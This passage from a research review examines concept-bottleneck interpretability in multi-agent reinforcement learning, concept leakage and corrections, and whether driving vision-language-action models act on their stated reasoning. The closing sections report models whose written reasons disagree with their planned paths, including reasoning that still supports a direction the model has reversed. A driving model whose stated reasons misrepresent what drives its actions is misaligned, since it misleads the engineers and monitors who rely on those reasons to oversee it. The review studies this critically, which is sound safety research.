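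4. The network gives each slot two weights. One depends on how well the slot matches the shared context, and the other on how it combines with the other agents' slots.
5. A linear formula turns the weighted sum of the slots into a value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

Training also uses the slots for two reconstruction tasks. One decoder reconstructs each agent's observation from its slots, which discourages the slots from becoming unrelated to what the agent sees. A second decoder reconstructs the full state of the battle from the shared context.

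Overwriting p in this design can change an agent's action, so ELV meets the most basic requirement, which CMQ fails. But p is a small part of what passes through the layer. The slots hold 16 × 16 = 256 numbers, four times as many as the list that feeds them, so the layer is hardly a bottleneck. Both embeddings are calculated from the agent's current history, so setting p to 0 replaces one set of 16 informative numbers with another rather than removing the information from the slot.

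The shared context raises a different problem, because every agent needs every other agent's slots at every step. *Escaping Local Views* states that the agents infer this context from the concepts at execution too, and those concepts are the whole team's. For the merging cars, a radio link would have to deliver car B's 256 numbers to car A several times a second. If the link failed, A's value estimates would change even though nothing on the road had. An investigator with only A's log could not fully reconstruct why A accelerated, because B's slots had influenced the result.

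Sharing of this kind also makes some comparisons hard to interpret. Ellis and colleagues describe SMAC as a benchmark in which agents don't communicate explicitly, and methods such as QMIX work within that limit. In one foraging experiment with six agents, the ELV researchers set the agents' sight range to 2, 4 or 8 squares. ELV's final returns were similar at all three distances. MA²E, a method in which agents guess what they cannot see, did much worse than ELV at 2 and 4 squares and about as well at 8.

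The paper credits ELV's concept-based representation for this result. A simpler explanation is that six agents can make up for their limited individual views by sharing what they see, with or without readable concepts. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by cutting the link between ELV's agents after training, or by giving MA²E's agents a link of the same size.

### Labels assigned after training

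Training doesn't specify what each slot represents, so the researchers label the slots afterwards. For each slot and each part of the observation, such as "enemy 1" or "last action", they measure how sensitive the decoder's reconstruction of that part is to small changes in the slot. They then assign each part its own slot, choosing the assignment with the highest total sensitivity.

This rule gives every part of the observation a slot, however weak the connection. It can also withhold the most natural label from a slot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three slots have these sensitivities:

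| Slot | Enemy 1 | Teammate 1 | Unit type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The largest possible total is 1.51, which requires labelling slot A "teammate 1", slot B "enemy 1" and slot C "unit type". Slot A gets its label even though it is more closely connected to enemy 1. Slot C gets its label with a sensitivity of 0.01, which is almost no connection. Someone who saw only the three labels would have no reason to trust one less than another.

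Something like this may have happened in the real model. The researchers labelled the slots of a team trained on a map where three Stalkers fight five Zealots, and one of the labels is "unit type recognition". Every agent on that map is a Stalker and every enemy is a Zealot, so there is no difference in type to recognise.

The method labeled 11 of the 16 slots. The other five still contribute to the agents' values, so in practice they work like a residual. The sensitivities concern the decoder, whose output the agent does not use to choose actions, so a slot could be important for reconstructing enemy 1 but affect the action for some other reason.

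The labels are also hard to interpret. "Enemy unit 1 tracking" names a topic rather than making a claim that can be right or wrong, such as "B will yield". A probability of 0.9 for this label might mean that the enemy is close, visible, dangerous or worth attacking. Without a stated claim, there is no true value to compare with the estimate, so nobody can calculate the slot's accuracy, and an operator who wanted to correct the estimate would not know what value to enter.

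The most useful evidence about what the slots mean comes from following one slot through one episode. The slot labelled "enemy unit 1 tracking" was more active while that enemy was near the agent and became less active as it moved away, between about steps 15 and 30. Its activity dropped sharply when the enemy died at step 64. This fits the label but suggests a more precise one, such as "enemy 1 is alive and nearby". All five enemies may approach and retreat together, so the next step is to check whether the slot follows enemy 1 more closely than it follows the other four. The researchers could do this for every slot over many episodes, but they would have to repeat it after retraining because the slot numbers apply only to one trained model.

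### Overwriting the learned concepts

The researchers then tested how much the 11 labelled slots matter. In the same battle against five Zealots, they fixed one slot's probability at 0 ("absent") or 1 ("present") and ran 10 episodes for each setting. The unmodified team won all 10 episodes. The intervals below use the same Wilson formula as before.

| Label of the slot | Wins of 10, fixed at "absent" | 95% interval | Wins of 10, fixed at "present" | 95% interval |
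|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0 | 0–28% | 3 | 11–60% |
| Self | 0 | 0–28% | 6 | 31–83% |
| Movement direction | 1 | 2–40% | 7 | 40–89% |
| Enemy 1 | 1 | 2–40% | 2 | 6–51% |
| Enemy 2 | 6 | 31–83% | 6 | 31–83% |
| Last action | 6 | 31–83% | 9 | 60–98% |
| Enemy 4 | 6 | 31–83% | 7 | 40–89% |
| Enemy 5 | 7 | 40–89% | 8 | 49–94% |
| Unit type | 8 | 49–94% | 7 | 40–89% |
| Teammate 1 | 9 | 60–98% | 8 | 49–94% |
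| Teammate 2 | 9 | 60–98% | 9 | 60–98% |

The four slots labelled enemy 3, self, movement direction and enemy 1 clearly matter. If an overwrite had no effect, a fall from 10 wins to 3 or fewer would happen only about once in 300 comparisons. It is unclear whether the other seven slots matter. A fall from 10 wins to 6 would happen by chance about once in 12 comparisons, so it is weak evidence in a table with 22 of them.

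Some of ELV's slots therefore influence what the team does, which could not be shown for CMQ's concepts. That influence doesn't establish that the slots' labels are right. If the slot for enemy 3 meant what its label suggests, fixing it at "absent" should make the agents neglect enemy 3 and fight the others as before. Recording which enemies the agents attacked would have tested this directly, but the table has only wins and losses.

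The results for the five enemies are odd because all five are Zealots with the same abilities, yet the team never won with the enemy 3 slot fixed at "absent" and won 7 times out of 10 with the enemy 5 slot fixed at "absent". A gap that large is unlikely to be luck. One possible reason is that enemy 3 always arrives first or approaches from the same side, since the armies start every episode in the same places. The slot would then represent a role in that particular battle, which would not carry over to another. Another possible reason is that the slot holds important information that its label does not mention. Repeating the test with random starting positions would help distinguish between these explanations.

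### What do the teammate slots show about coordination?

*Escaping Local Views* concludes from this table that the concepts contribute unequally to coordination. But the two slots labelled as monitoring teammates had the smallest effects. Across their four settings, the team won 35 of 40 episodes, with an interval of 74 to 95 per cent for the win rate. That range is compatible with anything from no effect to losing one battle in four.

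The slots that clearly matter hold information about the enemies and the agent itself, which three agents would need even if they ignored each other. Ellis and colleagues describe this map as a test of kiting, in which a unit draws enemies into a chase and stays far enough ahead to take little damage. A Stalker can do much of that alone. The table is therefore some evidence that ELV's agents depend on what they know about the fight, but hardly any evidence that they use their teammate slots to coordinate.

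It also doesn't show that the agents fail to coordinate. Information about teammates can reach an agent through the shared context, the five unlabelled slots, or the embedding that remains when p is fixed. Each of the two teammate slots may also compensate when the other is overwritten, and nobody overwrote both at once. Simulated battles take little compute, and 100 episodes per setting would usually be enough to detect a fall from 100 to 90 per cent.

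The weights that each agent gives its teammates inside the network offer a second view of coordination. In the paper's example, agent 1 initially weighted its two teammates almost equally, at 0.502 and 0.498. Later, when agent 3 chased an enemy and agent 1 supported it from a distance, the weight for agent 3 rose to 0.541. This increase is consistent with the support, but it is small and comes from a single episode. The researchers also did not alter the weights to see whether agent 1 would stop giving support.

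### What can these benchmarks show?

A team might also win a StarCraft battle while making little use of what it observes. Ellis and colleagues trained agents that could see only their own identity and the number of steps since the battle began. These agents could not react to enemy positions, so they had to learn a sequence of actions and replay it. With one of the two training methods tested, they did as well as agents with full observations on four of the original maps. On several others they did worse but still won often. They failed to learn a good policy with either method on only four maps.

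The agents could still observe something, because they received the list of available actions. A unit can attack only enemies within range, so the list reveals when one is close. Even so, the result shows that agents needed to observe very little on some maps. The map with two Stalkers and three Zealots a side, which supplied all of CMQ's interpretability evidence, is one of the four where the restricted agents kept up. Because a clock is nearly enough to win on that map, it is hard to show there that CMQ can describe the state of the battle.

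In another experiment that bears directly on CMQ, they hid all the units' features and trained a network to predict the team values of a trained QMIX team. The typical error was 5 to 10 per cent of the average value for most of an episode, and about 15 per cent at its worst. CMQ's concepts help calculate the same kind of team value, so on such maps they could fit it quite well by tracking the time elapsed.

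Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2, a new version of the benchmark, to remove this shortcut. It randomizes soldier types and starting positions in every episode, and agents that saw only the time could not learn a good policy on any of its maps. ELV had higher win rates than its rivals on all six SMACv2 maps the researchers tried. This is better evidence of skill than a win on a fixed map, but the labels and interventions come from a fixed map.

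More recent work suggests that the old maps are less trivial than this may sound. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined trained policies in 37 scenarios, including nine of the original maps in a faster version of the StarCraft battles. Agents with a memory did significantly better than agents without one on all nine. On six of them, what one agent had seen and done helped predict a teammate's next action beyond what the teammate's own history could. The same was true of two out of three maps in the SMACv2 style.

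These findings do not fully contradict the earlier ones. A memory can help an agent keep track of hidden enemies, but it can also serve as a clock for replaying a sequence of actions. Tessera and colleagues note that they measured statistical dependence in the policies the agents happened to learn, and did not measure cause and effect or what the maps require. Their results make it plausible that StarCraft teammates use information about one another, but testing whether a particular concept carries that information still requires intervening on the concept.

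A higher win rate doesn't show whether the concepts are readable, because it depends only on the agents' actions, not on the labels. If someone shuffled the 11 labels among ELV's slots, the labels would no longer mean anything, but the agents would take the same actions and win the same battles.

ELV's own tests also show that other parts of the system contribute to its win rates. During training, its agents earn a bonus for reaching situations in which the next concepts are hard to predict, which encourages them to explore. On one of the hardest maps, the full system won more than 90 per cent of its battles, but without the bonus its agents got stuck with a poor strategy. QMIX had no such bonus. On another hard map, removing the decoder that reconstructs observations hurt performance the most. The paper attributes this to the variety of unit types, although the team's six soldiers on that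 map are all the same type.

Poupart and colleagues object that built-in concepts often reduce performance. The win rates of ELV and CMQ still count against this objection, since both add a concept layer and lose nothing in the games tested. The evidence would be stronger if people could read the layers, because the claimed trade-off is between performance and interpretability, and a layer that nobody can interpret does not test it.

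Better tests of learned team concepts already exist. In one SMACv2 setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can keep seeing it, so the others have to infer its position from their teammate's actions. QMIX and a second leading method struggled to reach even modest win rates in this setting. A slot for "my teammate can see an enemy that I can't" would be useful there, and researchers could check it against the game's records.

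Foraging offers an even simpler standard for checking learned concepts. Every agent and every piece of food has a level, and a group can collect the food only if the agents' levels add up to at least the food's level. Whether two agents can collect a piece of food together is therefore a concept that matters for cooperation, and it can be checked by adding their levels. Neither paper reports whether any of its learned concepts matches this one.

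## Why can a concept layer with accurate labels still mislead?

Researchers can use records such as the levels in the foraging game to check whether a concept's label is accurate. But even when the label is accurate, the concept's value can carry extra information, which is called leakage, and later stages may act on it.

Suppose car A has a strict bottleneck with no concept for pedestrians. Someone occasionally stands beside a broken-down car at the end of the ramp, and the policy lost a lot of reward in training when it accelerated towards them. The network could therefore learn to output 0.93 for "B will yield" when the ramp is clear and 0.90 when a pedestrian is near, and to accelerate only if the value is above 0.915. B does yield in both scenes below.

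| Scene | Estimate of "B will yield" | Action | Action after an engineer enters 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp clear | 0.93 | accelerate | accelerate |
| Pedestrian near | 0.90 | brake | accelerate |

Both estimates are correct, so both would pass an accuracy test. An engineer who is certain that B will yield might enter 1. That value is also correct, but it removes the only information about the pedestrian, and the car accelerates.

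Researchers call this example task leakage because the extra information concerns the right action. In inter-concept leakage, one concept's value carries information about another concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an image recognition model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young" because this helps it predict "male".

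### Why missing concepts encourage leakage

A policy with a strict bottleneck and no pedestrian concept can avoid pedestrians only by encoding their presence in another concept's value. The penalty for wrong concept estimates does little to discourage this. With squared error, outputting 0.90 instead of 0.93 when the true value is 1 adds about 0.005 to the penalty, which is tiny compared with the penalty for a collision.

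One way to detect leakage is to ask whether a model does better than its concepts should allow. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) define the surplus as

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, 0)

The researchers tested this on pictures of ten kinds of clothing, using eight broad concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts cannot separate a shirt from a pullover, so the best possible predictor given only their true values would be right 60 per cent of the time. An ordinary concept bottleneck predicted the concepts with 97 per cent accuracy, yet it identified the clothing correctly 91 per cent of the time, 31 points above that limit. When the researchers replaced its concept estimates with the true values, its accuracy fell to 60 per cent.

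Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.90 and 0.93. Two models that pass on only yes-or-no values scored 52 and 58 per cent on the clothing task. Kalampalikis and colleagues' design lets each concept influence only the classes its designers linked to it. Without a residual, it scored 57 per cent and had no surplus. Preventing leakage therefore lowered accuracy by more than 30 points in each case. Rounding would make car A's log a more faithful record, but the car would no longer brake for the pedestrian.

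The measure can't detect leakage when the true concepts are enough for perfect accuracy, because no model can then exceed the ceiling. Other tests can detect it in some of these cases. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* starts with the concepts whose true values correlate most weakly with the answer, adds the others in order of correlation, and checks whether the learned values predict the answer better than the true ones as the set grows. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images. A model that depends on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance.

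For a policy, the formula would use reward instead of accuracy. The ceiling would be harder to find, because researchers would have to estimate it by training a second policy on the true concepts. If that policy fell short of the best possible reward, the first policy would seem to leak more than it does. The second policy would also need a memory if the first has one, since two seconds of true concept values can reveal more than a single reading.

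### The case for removing leakage

Many researchers treat leakage as a defect. Almudévar and colleagues hold that it makes a model both harder to interpret and harder to correct. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, make its absence a condition of faithfulness. On their account, a concept layer must detect its concepts accurately and must carry nothing else. They measure task leakage for concept i as

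max(0, [I(estimate of i; Y) − I(true value of i; Y)] / H(Y))

Here Y is the correct answer, I is mutual information and H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before any concept is known. In the ramp example, suppose a pedestrian is near in half of the scenes where B yields. In those scenes, the true value of "B will yield" gives no information about whether to brake, while the estimate gives one bit, so the leakage is 1, the highest score.

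Moreau and colleagues added a penalty based on this quantity to the training objective. On news articles with photographs, the penalty cut task leakage by 73 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 98.2 to 98.0 per cent. Early in training, the values for "athletic performance" differed between articles about food, music and technology, where the concept should hardly matter. Those differences had nearly disappeared by a later stage. Of the four models they compared, only their full model became consistently more accurate as they corrected more concepts.

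The news task had only four categories, which left little room for the concept layer to reduce accuracy. On a harder task with 15 bird species, the same design scored 79 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for a network with no concept layer. The "true" values used for corrections were similarity scores from other models, so the experiment does not show how the model would respond to a person's corrections.

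### The case for keeping some of it

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the usual goal is wrong. Designers can rarely list every concept that matters, so a model that uses only its listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to deploy. The paper defines "leakage" broadly to include information that travels through a residual, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let C be the true concepts, X the input, and R the unlabelled information that remains when someone corrects the concepts.

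- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Once the concepts are known, the unlabelled part tells later stages as much about the answer as the whole input would.
- Localisation: I(Y; estimate of i | everything else in the layer) ≈ I(Y; true value of i | the other true concepts). The number that a person overwrites carries what that concept contributes to the answer, and the rest of the layer does not duplicate it.

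The code of 0.90 and 0.93 fails the first condition because the correction destroys the information about the pedestrian. A car that kept this information in a residual could meet both conditions, and the engineer could then correct "B will yield" without affecting the car's response to the pedestrian.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second loss to training, which is the error the model makes when all its concepts have their true values. The reason is a short piece of algebra. The uncertainty that remains after full correction is

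H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change the first term on the right, so it can reduce the total only by putting more relevant information into R. This assumes that corrections replace only the concept values and that the final stage can represent the right probabilities. Localisation has no such proof, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it follows from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions.

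The main evidence comes from a test of identifying 200 bird species using only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model with 500 unlabelled numbers beside its concepts, trained with the extra loss, identified 73 per cent of the birds, compared with 48 per cent for a model with minimal leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections helped the leaky model more. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs each model weighted most heavily for each species, and found that the two models shared an average of 4.3. When the leaky model was trained without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0. Two low-leakage models trained from different random starts shared 4.5.

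This is a strong reply to the claim that leakage always ruins correction, but a weaker one for anyone who has to investigate an accident. If car A brakes for a pedestrian who appears only in the residual, the log records that B will yield and the gap is long enough, but not why the car braked. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that partial explanations are still useful, and that a leak-free model with the same incomplete list of concepts could explain no more. That comparison is correct, but the investigator may need the part that is left unexplained. The paper also sets aside safety objections, including shortcuts and distribution shift, as legitimate but not specific to concept models.

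### When a correct value makes the output worse

The reply came in October 2026. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = (average error after correcting S) − (average error with no corrections)

The residual stays fixed throughout. A positive η means that true information made the model worse on average. η can provably be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

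The proof constructs a model with one concept and one residual number. For car A, the concept could be "B will block the gap". The right braking force is 1 unit if only B will block, 10 if only a pedestrian is near, 11 if both are true and 0 if neither is. The residual is 0 if the concept estimate matches whether a pedestrian is near and 1 if it doesn't, so later stages have to combine the two numbers to work out whether a pedestrian is near.

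Suppose a pedestrian is near and B will not block, but the concept estimate is wrong.

| | Truth | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B will block the gap | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Residual | – | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian near, as recovered by later stages | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Braking force | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Before the correction, the car braked slightly too hard. Afterwards it does not brake at all, because the residual still indicates a match with the old estimate. If the estimate is wrong 5 per cent of the time, correcting it raises the average squared error from 0.05 to 5. The problem remains even with better estimates. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the residual falls short of sufficiency by only about 0.01 bits out of 1, but if the pedestrian requires 100 units of braking, a correction still raises the average squared error from 0.001 to 10.

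The theorem shows that such a network can exist, but not that training tends to produce one. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the two conditions cannot guarantee useful corrections, because a correction's effect depends on how the final stage uses its inputs. The extra loss in *In Defense of Information Leakage* would also penalise this network heavily, since its error after full correction is large. Training would probably move the information about the pedestrian directly into the residual. The theorem is therefore better evidence against using the two conditions as a safety check than against training with the extra loss.

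The experiments are a more serious problem for that loss, because the loss covers only the case in which every concept is correct. A partly corrected list can be a combination that did not appear in the final stage's training. Verghese and colleagues tested this with bird models that each had 50 concepts, correcting them one at a time in 512 random orders. With the extra loss, correcting all 50 reduced the average error, but in 91 per cent of the orders the model was at some point worse than with no corrections. A similar effect could explain why some partial corrections lowered the win rate in the robot tag trials.

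Their remedy, the monotonic objective, penalises any single step that makes matters worse:

average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

During training, the method picks a random set of concepts that are already correct and one more to correct. It updates the residual and the final stage but not the concept estimates, so the model cannot lower the penalty by distorting its labels.

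| Training of the bird models | Change in error after correcting all concepts | Largest increase in error along the way | Orders with a harmful stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without either loss | +0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
| With the full-correction loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| With both losses | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

The monotonic objective cut the worst increase in error by 93 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. Half of the orders still had a harmful stage, but any rise in error counts as harmful, however small, so the problem is less serious than that share suggests. But every figure is an average over many images. A correction that helps on average can still worsen the prediction for some birds, and for a car each case matters. Harm was also greater where the concept list left out more of what the task required.

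Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, deal with the fixed residual more directly. Their model learns how concepts and residual numbers vary together and updates the residual after each correction. With one of each, the rule is

change in residual = (covariance / variance of the concept) × (change in concept)

If the variance is 1 and the covariance is −0.8, raising the concept by 2 lowers the residual by 1.6. The method was more accurate than rival models on image tasks with missing concepts, and corrections remained effective. It seems sensible for car A, provided the learned covariance still holds on the road.

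### Concepts learned on the wrong data

A concept layer can also mislead without any leakage. Developers sometimes train the concept stage on a separate, well-labelled collection of images because they have no concept labels for the task itself. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this with drawings of single objects that differed in shape, colour and texture. They trained the concept stage in several ways, then compared a final stage that learned from whatever concept values it received with one that applied the true rule, such as "red, striped and square means class 7". The second final stage's output is roughly what a person would conclude from reading the labels.

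| Training data for the concept stage | Concept accuracy on the task | Accuracy with learned final stage | Accuracy with true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Abstract patterns, correct labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Images from the task, 25% random label errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Images from the task, labels from an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

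The stage trained on abstract patterns was 98 per cent accurate on such patterns. Its concepts were often wrong on the task images, but the learned final stage compensated perfectly, so the errors were not visible in the overall score. Leakage does not explain the fall to 21 per cent, because a fixed rule cannot exploit hidden information in the concept values.

The last two rows show why the type of labelling error matters. Random mistakes mostly cancelled out in training. The object detector's mistakes were tied to particular features of the images, and the concept stage learned them as part of the concept. Developers who use another AI model to label "B will yield" should check when it goes wrong as well as how often. A labeller that always wrongly labels heavy lorries as yielding could do more damage than one that makes more mistakes at random.

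Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a warning test that needs no concept labels from the task. A simple classifier tries to tell the two sets of data apart from the network's internal activity. If its error rate is e, the estimated difference is

2 × (1 − 2e)

The estimate is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of datasets, its correlation with the extra errors the concept stage made on new data was above 0.9. In a similar test with real bird photographs, the correlation was above 0.85. Engineers could apply the estimate to car A by comparing simulated merges with recordings from the road.

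Distribution shift also makes leakage more dangerous. Suppose road conditions raise all of car A's estimates by 0.02. The value for a scene with a pedestrian rises to 0.92, above the threshold, so the car accelerates. The label "B will yield" is still correct, so an engineer would see nothing to fix. If the information about the pedestrian is in a residual instead, the shift may corrupt the residual, and correcting the concepts will not repair it. Espinosa Zarlenga cites earlier work in which leakage severely weakened corrections after a shift.

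### What changes in a team that acts over time?

These results all come from supervised prediction, mostly on images. No published study appears to have calculated Λ or the mutual-information measures of leakage for a multi-agent policy. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* lists leakage from more complex bottlenecks, such as graphs of concepts, as an open question even for single agents.

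Reward fell only slightly when Grupen gave the agents in Clean Up the true value of every concept, which suggests little leakage but doesn't rule out a large leak. True values correct the agents' mistakes, which should raise reward, but they also erase any hidden information, which should lower it. These two effects could nearly cancel out. The check also doesn't test what happens when only some concepts are corrected.

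The definition of harm needs to change too, because a correction to car A also affects its later observations. The natural equivalent is

harm(S) = average total reward with no corrections − average total reward with S corrected at every step

Engineers can't calculate the effect of correcting concepts from recorded data alone, because it contains only what happened without the correction. They would have to run new simulations for each set of corrected concepts. With five concepts per agent, there are 32 sets for one agent, 1,024 for two agents and more than 33 million for five. To compute a monotonic objective for a team, they would have to sample a very small share of those sets.

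Zabounidis and colleagues put the recurrent layer before the concept layer, so correcting a concept's value doesn't correct the network's memory. If car A has the same design and acts ten times a second, correcting one step makes it brake for only a tenth of a second. At the next step, the network will probably produce the same wrong estimate from its memory, and the car will accelerate again. An engineer would have to repeat the correction at every step and know when the corrected value was no longer true.

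That could happen quickly, because the correction itself can make the value false. A model's prediction doesn't change the color of a bird's wing, but A's behavior can change what B does. Suppose the simulator's record shows that B yielded when A accelerated, so an engineer enters "B will yield: 1". If the new value makes A hesitate, perhaps because of leakage, B may go first, making the value false for the current merge even though it was true of the recorded one.

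If A and B trained together, B may also have learned to depend on A's leakage. A slowed down whenever its value dropped to 0.90, and B could have learned to slow down too because this usually meant trouble ahead. After a correction, A no longer slows down, and B loses its warning. Retraining A alone to remove the leakage would also remove this warning, even if it made A's log more faithful. A human driving car B would not have learned this habit during A's training but would still react to what A does.

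A simulator could separate these effects. Researchers could correct A while B repeats its recorded actions, then rerun the same merge with B free to respond. The difference in harm between the two runs would be the effect of B's reaction, which no test on images can measure.

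## Do the reasons that driving models state match how they drive?

The concept layers discussed so far output numbers, but many recent driving models have a readable stage made of words. Before such a model outputs a trajectory, a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds, it writes a reason, such as "slow down because the light ahead is red", or names a manoeuvre, such as "change lane left". These vision-language-action models take in camera images and text, and output both text and a trajectory. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 130 methods for reasoning in automated driving in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*. They think the main advantage of written reasoning is that people can inspect it, and the main risk is that the text reads like reasoning when a separate part of the system produced the action.

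Each of these models drives one vehicle among other road users. Developers train them mostly on recordings of human drivers, not jointly with other cars.

### An open route around the words

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the process as two steps. Let x be everything the model receives, including the images, the car's recent motion and any instructions. The model first generates a text c from x, and then a trajectory a from both:

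c ~ p(c | x)

a ~ p(a | c, x)

The second step receives the input x as well as the text c. The text is therefore like a concept layer with a very large residual, because the whole input can bypass it. The input can also bypass the manoeuvre in models that name one instead of writing a sentence. *DriveMA* (2026) generates its path from both the input and the named manoeuvre. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) lets the model correct its list of manoeuvres before it outputs a path, which may improve the list but doesn't stop the input from bypassing it.

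Designs also differ in how the reasoning text can affect the planned path. These descriptions come from Manalu and colleagues and from Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*.

| Model | What it writes | What produces the path |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Reasoning in several steps | The same network, which continues from its own text to codes for movements |
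| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 (NVIDIA) | One sentence | A separate generator that can use the language network's image features as well as the sentence |
| ORION | Answers to questions about the scene | A planner that receives a summary vector instead of the text |
| OneVL | Reasoning text | A decoder that uses hidden states formed before the text |

Overwriting OneVL's text cannot change its path, just as overwriting CMQ's concepts could not change its agents' actions. For the other models, researchers have to test whether overwriting the text changes the path.

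### Driving well without cameras or reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a training set of about 50,000 scenes of human driving, each with a written explanation. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations after the fact, with access to the path the driver took. The researchers then trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on this data, leaving out different kinds of information, and tested them on 2,800 scenes in a simulator.

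| What the model had | Driving score (of 100) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, text about its motion and route, written reasoning | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Cameras and text about its motion and route | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Text about its motion and route only | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Cameras and written reasoning | 79.2 | 6.58% |

The third version had no cameras and wrote no reasons, yet it drove as well as the first. The test partly explains this result, because most cars carry on roughly as before over three seconds, and the other vehicles in the simulator did not react to the model's car. A planner that continues its recent motion can therefore score well without camera images.

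Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether any one model's path depends on its text. But Song and colleagues also tested the fully equipped model on its own. They replaced the decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let it plan. The average score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. Some paths could have changed without moving the average much, but the score would surely have dropped much further if the model had usually followed the wrong decision.

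To find out what the model did rely on, Song and colleagues falsified its motion data. Their causal probe adds a sideways speed equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed v, then compares the endpoints of the plans made with and without it over a planning period T:

sensitivity = (distance between the two endpoints) / (δ × v × T)

A car travelling at 10 metres per second with δ = 0.1 would drift 3 metres in three seconds, so a sensitivity of 1 means that the endpoint moved 3 metres. In 300 scenes with δ = 0.1, the average sensitivity was 2.17 and the endpoint moved 5.9 metres. It is reasonable for the model to use the measured speed, since every planner needs it, but the model reacted to the false speed more than twice as strongly as the drift would justify, although the images had not changed.

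In a second probe, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a past movement to the left became one to the right. The planned manoeuvre also reversed. In every sample they inspected, the stated reasoning still correctly supported the original direction, so an engineer who read only the reasoning would not have noticed the error.

They also measured attention, the weight the network gives to each part of its earlier input and output. While planning, the model gave less than 3 per cent of its attention to the images but about a fifth to the written reasoning. The attention figures alone would therefore not show that the model ignored its reasoning, and the replaced decisions are much stronger evidence that it did.

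### How often do the words and the path agree?

Wagner and colleagues tested ten newer models on rare situations, such as road closures, accidents and construction zones, from KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 recorded scenarios. These make a better test because almost any text fits a car that keeps its lane at a steady speed. A classifier extracted four steering and acceleration actions from each text and compared them with the planned path. All four matched in 3 to 50 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. Alpamayo 2, which planned the best paths, reached only 14 per cent.

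The requirement that all four actions match makes these figures look especially low. Alpamayo 1.5 matched 61 per cent of individual actions, and if matches were independent, all four would agree in

0.61⁴ ≈ 14 per cent

of scenarios. The observed figure was 16 per cent. A useful comparison would be the match rate when each path is paired with a text from another scene, because some agreement will occur by chance.

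People who judged Alpamayo 1.5 found more agreement. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 pairs of texts and paths in simulated versions of real scenes. They first checked whether each text matched what the cameras showed, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third of the texts failed, mostly because they described something that was not there, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. For 74 of the 100 reliable texts, the path carried out the stated manoeuvre.

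The texts were least reliable for the maneuvers that matter most in merging. Reviewers accepted 61 of 75 texts about keeping a lane, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes, 6 of 13 about searching for a gap and 3 of 8 about yielding. These numbers are small, but the pattern is plausible because a gap is harder to judge than a lane marking.

Manalu and colleagues report much worse agreement for the same model. When Alpamayo 1.5 stated that it would go left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. Their measure of direction may explain part of this mismatch, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane while the road bends right still ends up to the right of where it started. Yu and colleagues had the same problem when they built an automatic monitor to detect mismatches. Giving the monitor the car's position relative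 to the lane improved its performance with all four language models they tried as judges.

Bends cannot easily explain the whole result, though, because AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset. AutoVLA may have described full turns more often, which are easy to recognise from an endpoint, while Alpamayo described small adjustments.

A mismatch can be a useful warning even if the words have no effect on the path. In Yu and colleagues' reliable pairs, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. The 95 per cent intervals are 14 to 46 per cent and 1 to 9 per cent, so the difference is probably real. The text provides a second assessment of the scene, but an incomplete one, because two unsafe paths matched their texts and the monitor often raised false alarms.

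### What happens when somebody changes the words?

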